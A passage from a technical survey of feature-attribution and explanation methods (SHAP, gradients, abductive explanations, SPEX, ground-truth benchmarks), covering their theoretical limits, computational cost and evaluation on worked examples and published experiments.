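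A study of cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it needs variables with a range of values and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. But a yes-or-no variable can also have a score of zero and still affect the output. In the two-variable counterexample from *The Explanation Game*, x1 has a SHAP score of 0 at (1, 1), although changing x1 from 1 to 0 changes the output by 2a.

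The theorem concerns the worst case, but errors can also be common on average. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form a·x² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is positive if a is above 1/2. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between 1/2 and 1, the score is positive only when a is above a threshold greater than 2. The score and the slope therefore have opposite signs at least 28% of the time. The published statement omits the condition that the baseline values average 0.

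The experiments used ten neural networks trained on each of eight datasets. The correct answers came from moving one variable up and down by 10% of its range and recording the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On the five tabular datasets, three local methods sometimes did much better: gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence than the tabular ones because each variable was a single pixel, and the SHAP software estimated scores by blocking out groups of pixels. The tabular results show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail on ordinary trained networks.

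### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To test whether the output depends on a variable, we can try n random values of it within a range of length δ. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit, and that it moves by at least ε somewhere well inside the range. It then differs from its original value over a stretch at least 2ε/L long, so the chance that all n tries miss the change is at most

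(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries find the change at least 92% of the time, and a variable with no effect never causes a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that may have to change together. For ten variables, the paper gives roughly 20,000 runs for over 90% sensitivity.

### Which measures escape the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete and depends only on the model's behaviour near the instance. If the gradient is nonzero, its sign shows whether a small enough increase in the variable raises or lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues state a version of this for a whole class of models. That version also needs a limit on how quickly slopes can change, since otherwise no single distance is small enough for every model in the class. The theorem doesn't cover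 LIME either, because LIME isn't complete, but LIME's linear approximation isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

A measure that gives up completeness can still fail. The Banzhaf index isn't complete, but it gives the same scores as the Shapley value for a model that uses only one variable, and the proof needs only such models. The same is true of the measure in Quantitative Input Influence that randomises one variable and records the average change in output. The published proof covers marginal SHAP but not conditional SHAP. The two are equal when the variables are independent, so conditional SHAP fails at least in that case.

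A user can draw conclusions about a specific change from a measure that tests that change. For example, flipping a yes-or-no variable at an instance shows whether the flip changes the decision. Sufficient sets are also useful, because a variable that belongs to no abductive explanation (a minimal sufficient set) cannot change the decision by itself, whatever value it takes. A Shapley value of zero in the sufficiency game therefore justifies this conclusion, but a SHAP score of zero does not. Sufficient sets do not show whether a variable should go up or down to change the decision.

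### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Even if a score describes one model correctly, the next model trained on the same data may have a different one. Caraker and colleagues study this for global scores, such as the average size of a variable's SHAP values, when variables are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places j above k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
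- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it places one of every two variables above the other, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores summing to the output.

Their theorem assumes that, for any two variables j and k in a correlated group, some model gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. A complete ranking must place one variable above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of them, because the two models score j and k in opposite orders. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete.

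The argument depends mainly on this assumption, which is easiest to justify by symmetry. If swapping j and k does not change the distribution of the data, then swapping them inside a model swaps their scores without changing its accuracy. For example, when x2 is always a copy of x1, a model that returns x1 and a model that returns x2 are equally accurate, but marginal SHAP gives the whole score of 1/2 at (1, 1) to whichever variable the model returns. A random choice during training may determine which model we get.

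Correlation alone does not make the order of two variables unstable, although the paper's subtitle suggests it does. In a dataset of Lending Club loans, no correlated pair changed order, even though one pair had a correlation of 0.86, because one variable in each pair was clearly more important. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between models. Part of the instability in that dataset came from using a different test set each time; with a fixed test set, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

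Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated variables had one order in most of the models and the reverse order in more than 10% of them. In a simulation of lending with 25 models, the main reason given for a rejection depended on which model produced the explanation for 43% of rejected applicants.

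The group checked 305 theorems and lemmas with the proof checker Lean. For the impossibility theorem, this verifies that the contradiction follows from the assumption, but not that any real training method produces models that disagree. The numerical predictions rest on further assumptions and are less reliable. At a correlation of 0.9, the idealised formula 1/(1 − ρ²) predicts that boosted trees will use the favoured variable in 5.3 times as many splits as the other. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

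### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages their scores, so variables with the same role tend towards equal scores. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate at which variables in the same group changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. The paper reports a rate of zero with 50, but only 50 models were available, so every average probably used the same ones. The paper's formula suggests about 120 models are needed to bring the rate down to 5%.

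Averaging loses the order of the variables within a group. Caraker and colleagues consider this no real loss because the order would change with the next training run anyway. But if the particular model that rejected an applicant used only income, a stable report that income and debt were jointly responsible would still be wrong about that model. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend giving that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

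In the example of the copied variable, the averaged scores are 1/4 and 1/4, the same as each model's conditional SHAP scores. Here averaging, like conditioning, describes what the data support and hides which variable a model uses. The example also shows a gap in the group's claim that conditional SHAP cannot avoid the impossibility when two variables have equal causal effects. Their proof requires a model whose two conditional scores differ, and no such model exists when the variables are exact copies.

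### Building scores without the usual axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and the null-variable property too restrictive. They show that if a method also satisfies linearity, each score it gives for a smooth model equals a gradient times the variable's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is small if the model is nearly linear and small changes to a model have only a limited effect on its scores. In that case, all methods with these properties give similar scores and may share known faults of gradient methods, such as a tendency to pick out edges in images.

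This constraint is weaker for strongly curved models. For x² at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, the gradient term is 2 and the remainder is −1, so the remainder is as large in magnitude as the score.

Their alternative keeps linearity and starts from very simple functions. For example, a function of two variables between 0 and 1 might equal 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, where the rectangle runs from a to b along x1 and from c to d along x2. One option is to give x1 a score of d − c if its value lies between a and b, and 0 otherwise. If the rectangle covers nearly the whole range of x2, the output depends mainly on x1, so x1 should get a high score.

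Sums of small rectangles can approximate any continuous model. Linearity and a continuity condition therefore extend these choices to the whole model, where the score of x1 becomes

∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy.

This is the average output when x1 keeps its value and x2 varies, as in a partial dependence plot. Choosing different rectangles gives other methods. In general, a score is a weighted sum or integral of the model's outputs, and choosing a method means choosing the weights, which may be negative.

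The freedom to choose weights could help with recourse. If we put positive weights just above the variable's actual value and negative weights just below it, the score measures whether the output is rising there. But the framework doesn't determine which weights to use, and natural choices can give misleading scores. For the model f = x1, the integral above gives x1 a score equal to its value, but the corresponding integral for x2 is always 1/2, even though the model ignores x2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show how to find weights that correctly identify the important variables of a linear model, but this requires knowing those variables in advance.

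### Conclusions that remain sound

One correct reply to the impossibility theorems is that they rule out certain inferences from the scores, not the scores themselves. For 3x − 2x² at x = 1, a score of 1 is the exact difference from the baseline output, even though the function is falling there. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that attributions have meaning only relative to their mathematical assumptions, and that studies should therefore report those assumptions.

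However, reporting the assumptions does not make the missing inferences valid. The user in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues already knows the method, the instance and the baseline, but still can't tell whether the model's output rises or falls as the variable increases. Knowing something about the model does help. For example, if we know it is linear, we can divide a variable's marginal SHAP score by the variable's distance from its average to get the effect of a one-unit change, provided that distance isn't zero.

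Without such knowledge, exact scores support the following conclusions.

| Measure | What a user can conclude | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal Shapley values; Integrated Gradients where it is complete | The scores add up to the difference from the reference output. A nonzero score means the model uses the variable on some input. | A positive score means that raising the variable raises the output. |
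| Conditional Shapley values | A nonzero score means the model uses the variable or something statistically related to it. | The model uses the variable. |
| Gradient | A nonzero value gives the direction of the output's response to a small enough change. | A larger change has the same effect. |
| Flipping a variable at one instance | Whether that change alters the output. | A variable with no effect alone has none in combination. |
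| Global influence | How often flipping the variable changes the output, under a stated distribution. | The variable matters in a particular case. |
| Abductive explanations and the sufficiency game | An irrelevant variable cannot change the decision alone. A relevant one belongs to a smallest set of changes that can. | A relevant variable can change the decision alone. |
| Scores with the statistical association property | A variable scored as important is associated with the target. | The model uses the variable. |
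| Scores averaged over retrained models | Which variables tend to matter in models trained this way. | The same order holds in the model in use. |

In the running example, the SHAP score of +1/8 for x3 therefore shows that the classifier uses x3 on some input, but it does not show how changing x3 at (1, 0, 1) would affect the output.

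## What the measures cost to compute

We could calculate every Shapley value in the running example by hand because three variables form only eight sets. Each additional variable doubles the number of sets, so an exact calculation for n variables can require 2ⁿ evaluations of the value function. That is about a million for 20 variables and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small image. One evaluation may also take many runs of the model, such as one for each row of background data. Scores for large models are therefore usually estimates, which may lack the properties that justify the exact measure.

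Some measures avoid this problem. Computing a neural network's gradient takes only about as long as running the network a few times. We can estimate the global influence of a yes-or-no variable by drawing random inputs, flipping the variable in each and counting how often the output changes. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of variables. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at a limited number of points along its path. Completeness means the scores should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, the sum needs more points.

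### Exact Shapley values

Decision trees have enough structure to make exact SHAP scores quick to compute. Take a single background row that supplies the missing values. For each leaf, let a be the number of variables for which only the instance's value leads towards the leaf, and b the number for which only the background row's value does. The mixed input reaches the leaf when all of the first group come from the instance and all of the second from the background row. Each variable in the first group therefore gets

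(a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!

times the leaf's output, and each variable in the second group gets −a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)! times that output. If neither value of some variable leads towards the leaf, the leaf contributes nothing.

In the running example with baseline (0, 0, 0), the only leaf with output 1 that the mixed input can reach is the one for x1 = 0 and x3 = 1. Only the baseline has x1 = 0 and only the instance has x3 = 1, so x1 scores −1/2 and x3 scores +1/2, as before. Adding up the leaves' contributions and averaging over the background rows gives marginal SHAP scores in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. SHAP scores are additive, so the method also works for forests and boosted trees that add up the outputs of many trees.

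A faster version uses no background rows. At a split on an unknown variable, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. The resulting scores can differ from the exact conditional scores. If x3 is always the opposite of x2 in the training data, the faster version gives the running example scores of −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, while the exact conditional scores are −1/3, −1/12 and −1/12. A user who mistook the results for conditional scores would get the sign of x3's score wrong.

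Huang and Marques-Silva note that polynomial-time algorithms also exist for deterministic decomposable Boolean circuits, which include binary decision trees. In these circuits, the inputs to an AND gate share no variables, and the inputs to an OR gate are never true together. If the variables are independent, we can find the probability that the output is 1 by multiplying the input probabilities at each AND gate and adding them at each OR gate.

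Computing exact SHAP scores for neural networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. There is a short proof for the case where all inputs are equally likely. By completeness, the scores add up to the output minus the average output, so we can use them to calculate how many inputs get an output of 1. Since a neural network can represent any logical formula, computing the scores is at least as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy a formula, which is #P-hard.

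The scores can still be hard to compute with a single baseline. A single neuron can compute a weighted vote, and with an all-zero baseline its scores at an all-one input are the vote's Shapley values. Létoffé and colleagues cite a proof that computing these values is #P-complete, though it is quick when the weights are small whole numbers.

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) calculate guaranteed bounds on a neural network's SHAP scores without evaluating every set. Their algorithm groups the sets by which variables they include or exclude. It then bounds what a variable can add to any set in each group, multiplies these bounds by the group's total Shapley weight, and sums the results. In the running example, x2 adds between −1/2 and −1/4 to any set. If we split the sets by whether they contain x1, each group has a weight of 1/2, and x2 always adds −1/2 in one group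 and −1/4 in the other. Its score is therefore exactly −3/8, and no further splits are needed.

The algorithm bounds the outputs by tracking how far the values in each layer of the network can vary. Boetius and colleagues report that it handles orders of magnitude more sets than earlier exact methods could. It finishes immediately for linear models, but its worst-case running time is still exponential.

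### Permutation sampling

The most direct way to estimate Shapley values is to sample some of the possible orders of arrival. Marques-Silva and colleagues use a version that Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009:

1. Put the variables in a random order.
2. Evaluate the value function with no variables known.
3. Add the variables one at a time in that order, and record how much each one changes the value.
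4. Repeat with new random orders, and average the changes recorded for each variable.

In the running example, the order x3, x1, x2 takes the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4, back to 1/2 and then to 0, so the changes are +1/4 for x3, −1/4 for x1 and −1/2 for x2. The order x1, x2, x3 gives changes of 0, −1/2 and 0. Averaging the two orders gives estimates of −1/8, −1/2 and +1/8 for x1, x2 and x3, compared with exact values of −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8. Each order takes n + 1 evaluations of the value function and gives one observation per variable.

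If every contribution lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error after r orders:

P( |estimate − exact value| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2rε²).

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, we need r = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 740 orders. This number doesn't depend on how many variables there are, but the 95% applies to each variable separately. To have 95% confidence in the scores of 100 variables at once, we need about 1,660 orders. If contributions can range from −1 to 1, as they can for the expected output of a yes-or-no model, we need four times as many orders in both cases.

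An error of 0.05 may also be far too large. In the sufficiency game the scores add up to 1, so the average score of 784 pixels is about 0.0013. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million orders. In each order, only one variable makes the set sufficient, and adding more variables never makes it insufficient again, so a binary search can find that variable in about ten checks instead of 784.

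Estimates from permutation sampling satisfy completeness exactly, however few orders we use, because the changes recorded along each order add up to the total change. A variable that never changes the value function also gets an estimate of exactly zero. Marques-Silva and colleagues use this property to guarantee that irrelevant variables score zero in the sufficiency game. Symmetry holds only approximately, because one of two equivalent variables may come later in the sampled orders more often than the other.

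An irrelevant variable is guaranteed an estimate of zero, but a relevant variable can get zero too. In the sufficiency game, a relevant variable that gets credit in only one order out of 1,000 has about a 48% chance of getting none in a sample of 740 orders.

The error bound also assumes that we evaluate the value function correctly. If we use only the background row (0, 0, 0), the estimates for the running example converge to −1/2, 0 and +1/2. These values are correct for that baseline but not for eight equally likely inputs, and sampling more orders does not correct them.

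### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP treats the same calculation as a fitting problem. It looks for one number per variable such that adding up the numbers for the variables in a set, plus a constant, comes as close as possible to the value of that set. The fit must match the values of the empty set and the full set exactly. Any other set S has the weight

(n − 1) / [ (n choose |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

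where "n choose |S|" is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets count the most. Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence between this kind of regression and the Shapley value among the known links between methods. It holds exactly if the regression includes every set, but KernelSHAP normally uses a sample.

For three variables, the six sets between the empty and the full set all have the same weight. Fitting all six gives the exact scores of −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8. If the sample contains only the three single-variable sets, the fit gives −1/6, −5/12 and +1/12. These also add up to −1/2, because the regression constrains their sum. Checking completeness therefore can't reveal this error, although it can reveal errors in computing Integrated Gradients.

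Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's scores with exact scores and found that the values essentially never matched and the variable rankings almost never did. Sampling error may not explain the whole gap, because the exact scores assume that all inputs are equally likely and the software may use a different background distribution.

### Finding one abductive explanation

Finding a single abductive explanation requires only one sufficiency check per variable. We start with every variable fixed at its actual value and free them one at a time. Each time, we check whether the variables still fixed guarantee the decision. If they don't, we return the variable we just freed to its actual value.

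At (1, 0, 1), freeing either x1 or x2 breaks the guarantee, but freeing x3 doesn't, so the algorithm returns {x1, x2}. One pass is enough because if we can't free a variable while more variables are fixed, we can't free it later. But the result can depend on the order in which we try the variables. At (1, 1, 1), starting with x1 gives {x2, x3}, while starting with x3 gives {x1, x2}.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how hard it is to check whether the fixed values guarantee the decision. For a decision tree, we only need to look for a leaf that is compatible with those values but gives a different decision. For random forests and neural networks, the check is itself a hard problem.

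Checking against a sample of cases takes much less computation. Among the rows with a different decision, we cross out each one that differs from the instance on a fixed variable. The set of fixed variables is sufficient for the sample if none of these rows is left. In the full table of the running example, four rows have an output of 1. Fixing x1 = 1 crosses out two of them and fixing x2 = 0 crosses out the other two, so this pair is sufficient. If we fix x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, the row (1, 1, 1) is left, so that pair isn't sufficient. The time is proportional to the number of variables times the number of rows. The guarantee covers only the sample, so the explanations may be too short.

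### Smallest sets, complete lists and probabilities

The deletion algorithm finds an irreducible set, but not necessarily the one with the fewest variables. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews how much harder other goals are. The problems marked NP-hard in the table have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Those marked Σ₂ᵖ belong to a class believed to be harder still, where even checking one candidate can require solving an NP-hard problem.

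| Goal | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP scores | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| One abductive explanation | Polynomial | Hard |
| Abductive explanation with the fewest variables | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Contrastive explanation with the fewest variables | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Irreducible δ-relevant set | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Shapley values of the sufficiency game | No polynomial algorithm known | No polynomial algorithm known |

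Measures that count explanations, such as FFA, require all of them, and there may be exponentially many. Suppose a model has 20 pairs of yes-or-no variables and outputs 1 if every pair contains at least one 1. When all the variables are 1, we can guarantee the output by fixing one variable from each pair. That gives 2²⁰ abductive explanations, more than a million, but only 20 contrastive explanations, one for each pair. Other decisions can have far more contrastive explanations than abductive ones, and Huang and colleagues note that there can be exponentially many contrastive explanations.

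For a decision tree, contrastive explanations are easy to list. Each leaf with a different decision gives the set of variables whose values would have to change to reach it, and we keep only the smallest such sets. In the running example, the two leaves that output 1 give {x2} and {x1}. Huang and colleagues can therefore compute their AxFi scores for trees in polynomial time.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that, for Boolean circuits of the kind described above, no Shapley-type score that respects relevance can be computed in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Such a score is attractive because it is zero exactly for irrelevant variables, but this also makes it hard to compute, since computing it would determine which variables are relevant, which is itself a hard problem.

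Probabilistic guarantees make explanations shorter but harder to find. Testing one candidate set requires counting the completions that keep the decision. Finding a small δ-relevant set is NP^PP-hard for general logical formulas, tree ensembles and neural networks, which roughly means searching through candidates and solving a counting problem for each. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) proves the same hardness for a related problem with neural networks, and instead minimises a quantity that is easier to compute. The deletion algorithm fails even for decision trees, because adding a variable to a set can lower the probability that the decision is kept.

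Bassan and colleagues show that averaging over all instances removes this obstacle. Adding x3 to {x2} lowers the probability of keeping the output at (1, 0, 1), but it raises the average probability over the eight inputs from 5/8 to 3/4. The average can never fall when we add a variable, so the deletion algorithm works again. With a fixed dataset, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. However, the resulting set describes the model's decisions in general and may not suit one applicant's case.

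### Neural networks with guarantees

Formal explanations of neural networks usually rely on verification software, which tries to prove that no allowed input changes the decision. To make this feasible, researchers let each variable outside the explanation move only a small distance ε from its actual value. Any proof therefore covers only these small changes, and larger ones might still alter the decision.

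De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give an example with nine variables in which the software runs out of time. The software proves that the first five can vary together without changing the decision, finds a counterexample for the sixth, and times out on the seventh. The standard method then fixes the seventh variable, finds that the eighth can vary, and times out on the ninth. The explanation contains variables 6, 7 and 9, but only 6 has a counterexample to justify it.

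Their alternative labels variable 7 as unknown and lets it keep varying. The software then finds counterexamples for variables 8 and 9. The resulting explanation is larger, with variables 6, 7, 8 and 9, but it ranks 7 below the other three because only they have counterexamples.

The largest network tested has about 230,000 activation units and 17.2 million parameters. On images of handwritten digits, the standard method took about four hours per image and returned 452 of the 784 pixels on average. It found no counterexamples, so it included all of these pixels because their checks timed out. The new method took about 74 minutes and found counterexamples for 207 pixels, leaving 249 unknown. On colour photographs, the standard method took about seven hours and the new method about 109 minutes. These averages cover only three images per dataset.

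*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by freeing many variables at once. Testing variables separately can't show that this is safe. For "x1 or x2" at (1, 1), for example, we can free either variable but not both. FAME therefore calculates how much each variable could reduce the chosen class's lead in the worst case. If the lead is 5 and three variables could reduce it by at most 2, 2 and 3, we can safely free the first two together, but not all three.

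For a network that recognises traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds per image and returned 322 variables on average, compared with 185 seconds and 338 variables for the leading earlier method. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on colour photographs. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) proves sufficiency on a simplified version of the network and refines that version when necessary.

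Approximation affects the logical measures differently from sampling. FAME's bounds overestimate how far the output can move, so its sets remain sufficient for changes up to ε but may not be irreducible. For one digit network, a final run of an exact verifier reduced the average explanation from 122 pixels to 114, so some pixels in the first version were unnecessary. A pixel's presence in that version therefore didn't show that it was relevant.

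### Prompts for language models

Language models are far too large for these guarantees, but researchers can estimate how parts of a prompt interact by replacing some of the words with a placeholder and recording the output. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the output for each set S of remaining words as

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T),

where the sum runs over every set T of words. The coefficient F(T) measures the joint effect of the words in T. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" have a joint effect that separate word scores miss.

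SPEX assumes that only a few of the 2ⁿ coefficients are large and that these involve few words. It hides words according to an error-correcting code, which lets it identify the large coefficients the way a receiver repairs a noisy message. This works for prompts with about 1,000 parts. A prompt with 100 parts has about 79 million possible sets of up to five parts, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 runs of the model.

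*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by roughly a factor of ten. The method hides random parts of the prompt, trains boosted trees to predict the model's output, and reads the coefficients from the trees. Trees suit this task because when a set of prompt parts has a large joint effect, smaller sets within it usually have large effects too. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the tasks. In the experiments, a model with eight billion parameters was given inputs that included film reviews of 256 to 512 words and questions about texts of 64 to 128 sentences. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for partly hidden prompts about 15% to 25% better than a linear model without interactions.

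Newer work has extended the approach, but the evidence is still narrow. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) tests a related method, ProxySHAP, on a model that matches images with text, using 60 to 72 inputs and 1,000 to 100,000 runs. In this test, one of the method's correction steps took much more computing time without improving the estimates. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes SPEX as easy to transfer to other models, but notes that its developers tested it on only a few datasets.

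The assumption that only a few coefficients are large can also fail. If an answer depends on ten sentences all being present, the function has 1,024 coefficients of equal size, so a small subset of them can't approximate it well. Only about one random prompt in 1,000 would contain all ten sentences, so a method could predict almost every output correctly and still miss this dependence.

Shapley values are easy to calculate from the coefficients. The axioms imply that each word in T gets −2·F(T)/|T| if T has an odd number of words, and zero if the number is even. The Banzhaf index of a single word is −2 times that word's coefficient.

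The Banzhaf scores are likely to be more reliable than the Shapley estimates. Random hiding keeps about half of the words each time, so for a 400-word review, nearly all the test prompts contain between 170 and 230 words. The Banzhaf index depends mostly on prompts of this length, while the Shapley estimates also depend on the fitted function being right for much shorter and longer prompts than those used to fit it. The Shapley estimates also add up to the change in the fitted function's output, which may differ from the change in the model's output.

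## Building benchmarks with a known correct answer

Exact scores take too much computation for most large models, but researchers can build artificial problems with known correct scores, called the ground truth, and check whether an explanation method finds them. Such a benchmark consists of a model, some inputs to explain, a formal measure that supplies the ground truth, and a rule for comparing each method's scores with it. The choice of measure can determine which method ranks highest, because a method that estimates a different measure gets a lower rating even if its estimates are exact.

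Some benchmarks rely on human judgment instead. For ERASER, a collection of language tasks, people marked the words they considered evidence for each answer. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with good results on other tests often miss these words. Those methods may still be correct, since a model may base its answer on words that no person would have marked.

### The running example as a benchmark

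Suppose two methods explain the three-variable classifier at (1, 0, 1). Explainer A reports scores of −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, and explainer B reports −1/2, 0 and +1/2. We take the two variables with the largest absolute scores and count how many are also in the top two of the ground truth. A's top two are x1 and x2, and B's are x1 and x3.

| Measure used as ground truth | Its top two | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
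| Logical relevance | x1, x2 | 100% | 50% |
| Shapley value, all-zero baseline | x1, x3 | 50% | 100% |
| Association of each variable alone with the target | x2, x3 | 50% | 50% |

A wins under logical relevance, B wins under the baseline Shapley value, and they tie under association (if the target always equals the output). Both explainers compute their scores correctly. A's are the exact SHAP values when all eight inputs are equally likely, and B's are the exact Shapley values for an all-zero baseline. Testing more instances would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't help us choose which row to use.

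The same issue arises in *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), which proposes a method that filters noise out of a model's gradient and multiplies the result by the input. On two of the three artificial tasks used to test it, the ground truth is the true function's gradient times the input. For x0·x1 + x2 at (1, 1, 0.8), this gives scores of 1, 1 and 0.8. Shapley values with a zero baseline are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so they rank x2 first instead of last. Katakam's method had the highest average rank correlation with the ground truth on both tasks, 0.516 against 0.511 for SHAP on one and 0.534 against 0.466 on the other. The definition doesn't explain the whole result. The filter must also have helped, because multiplying the unfiltered gradient by the input did worse than SHAP on both tasks.

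### Placing the information in known variables

If researchers generate the data themselves, they can decide which variables carry information about the target. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, did this with grey images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each image contains one or two shapes made of four blocks, like the pieces in the game Tetris, on a noisy background. The pixels that make up the shapes are the ground truth. There are four tasks:

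- A T-shape near the top left marks one class and an L-shape near the bottom right marks the other. An empty corner is as informative as a filled one, so both positions count as important.
- The positions are the same, but the shape rescales the background instead of adding to it.
- Either shape can appear anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
- Both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

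The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so pixels outside a shape can become suppressor variables.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on models that classified at least 80% of the images correctly. Explanations were usually less accurate on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods in the tasks with moving shapes and matching shapes. Since an edge detector ignores the model, a method can evidently do well on this benchmark just by finding visible outlines.

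The poor results of the other methods are harder to interpret because the benchmark applies the group's association property. A method therefore scores lower if it correctly reports that a model uses background pixels to cancel noise.

The fourth task also doesn't fit the group's definition. Each shape is bright in half the images of each class, so no single pixel is associated with the class, just as the switch x1 is independent of the output in the running example. The paper treats its ground truth in this task as equivalent to statistical dependence, but they are equivalent only if we consider the pixels of both shapes together.

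### Changing the input and recording the output

Another approach is to train a model normally, change one part of an input at a time, and use the resulting changes in the output as the ground truth. These changes describe the model's behaviour even if it has learned something its designers did not intend.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a benchmark of 50 cartoon bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen from 2,592 possible combinations. A graphics program draws the birds with random backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints, and can redraw any image with a part missing. A part's correct score is how much the model's output for the predicted species falls when the image is redrawn without that part. To score an explanation, *FunnyBirds* adds up the explanation's pixel scores within each part, ranks the parts by these totals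 and compares the ranking with the correct one. The result is 1 if the rankings match, about 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if one reverses the other.

Among methods that give graded scores, results ranged from 0.24 to 0.79 across 24 combinations of method and model. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods are fairly good at finding important parts but unreliable at estimating how important each one is. They also consider whether one number per part is too simple a description of the model.

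The same benchmark also tests sufficiency. Since the designers know every species, they can list the sets of parts that are enough to identify a bird and measure how much of such a set an explanation includes. On a vision transformer, a type of image model, Integrated Gradients scored 0.89 on this test and RISE, which hides random regions of the image, scored 0.79. When the ground truth was the effect of removing each part, RISE scored 0.79 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.65. The reversal in the three-variable example therefore also occurs with real methods on a trained network.

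Removing one part at a time has the weakness described earlier for functions such as "x1 or x2". If the beak and wings are enough to identify a species, and so are the tail and feet, removing any single part may have little effect. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, which the real model may not do.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extended the approach to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 species that differ in shape. They then turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from its centre, so that removing a wing changes a stretch of the series. For tables, they used three variables between 0 and 1. A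 variable's correct score is the change in the model's output when that variable goes down by one step of 0.01.

They tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. The table shows the average similarity between each method's scores and the ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
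| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, two versions | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every kind of data. But the 0.980 for gradients in the last column was almost guaranteed, because the ground truth is the change for a step of only 0.01, which is nearly proportional to the gradient.

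The other methods in that column may be accurate answers to a different question. The model learned to output 1 when

0.5·sin(πx1/2) + 0.25·sin(πx2/2) + 0.125·sin(πx3/2) > 0.6.

At (1, 0.5, 0.5) the sum is about 0.77. The sine curve is flat at its peak, so lowering x1 by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0028 for x2 and 0.0014 for x3. If the model's output rises with this sum, the benchmark ranks x1 last. But relative to a baseline of zero, x1 contributes 0.5 to the sum, x2 contributes 0.18 and x3 contributes 0.09. x1 is also necessary, because the sum can't exceed 0.375 when x1 = 0. The benchmark would therefore penalize a method for ranking x1 first, even though both the baseline Shapley value and logical relevance support that ranking.

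### Writing the model by hand

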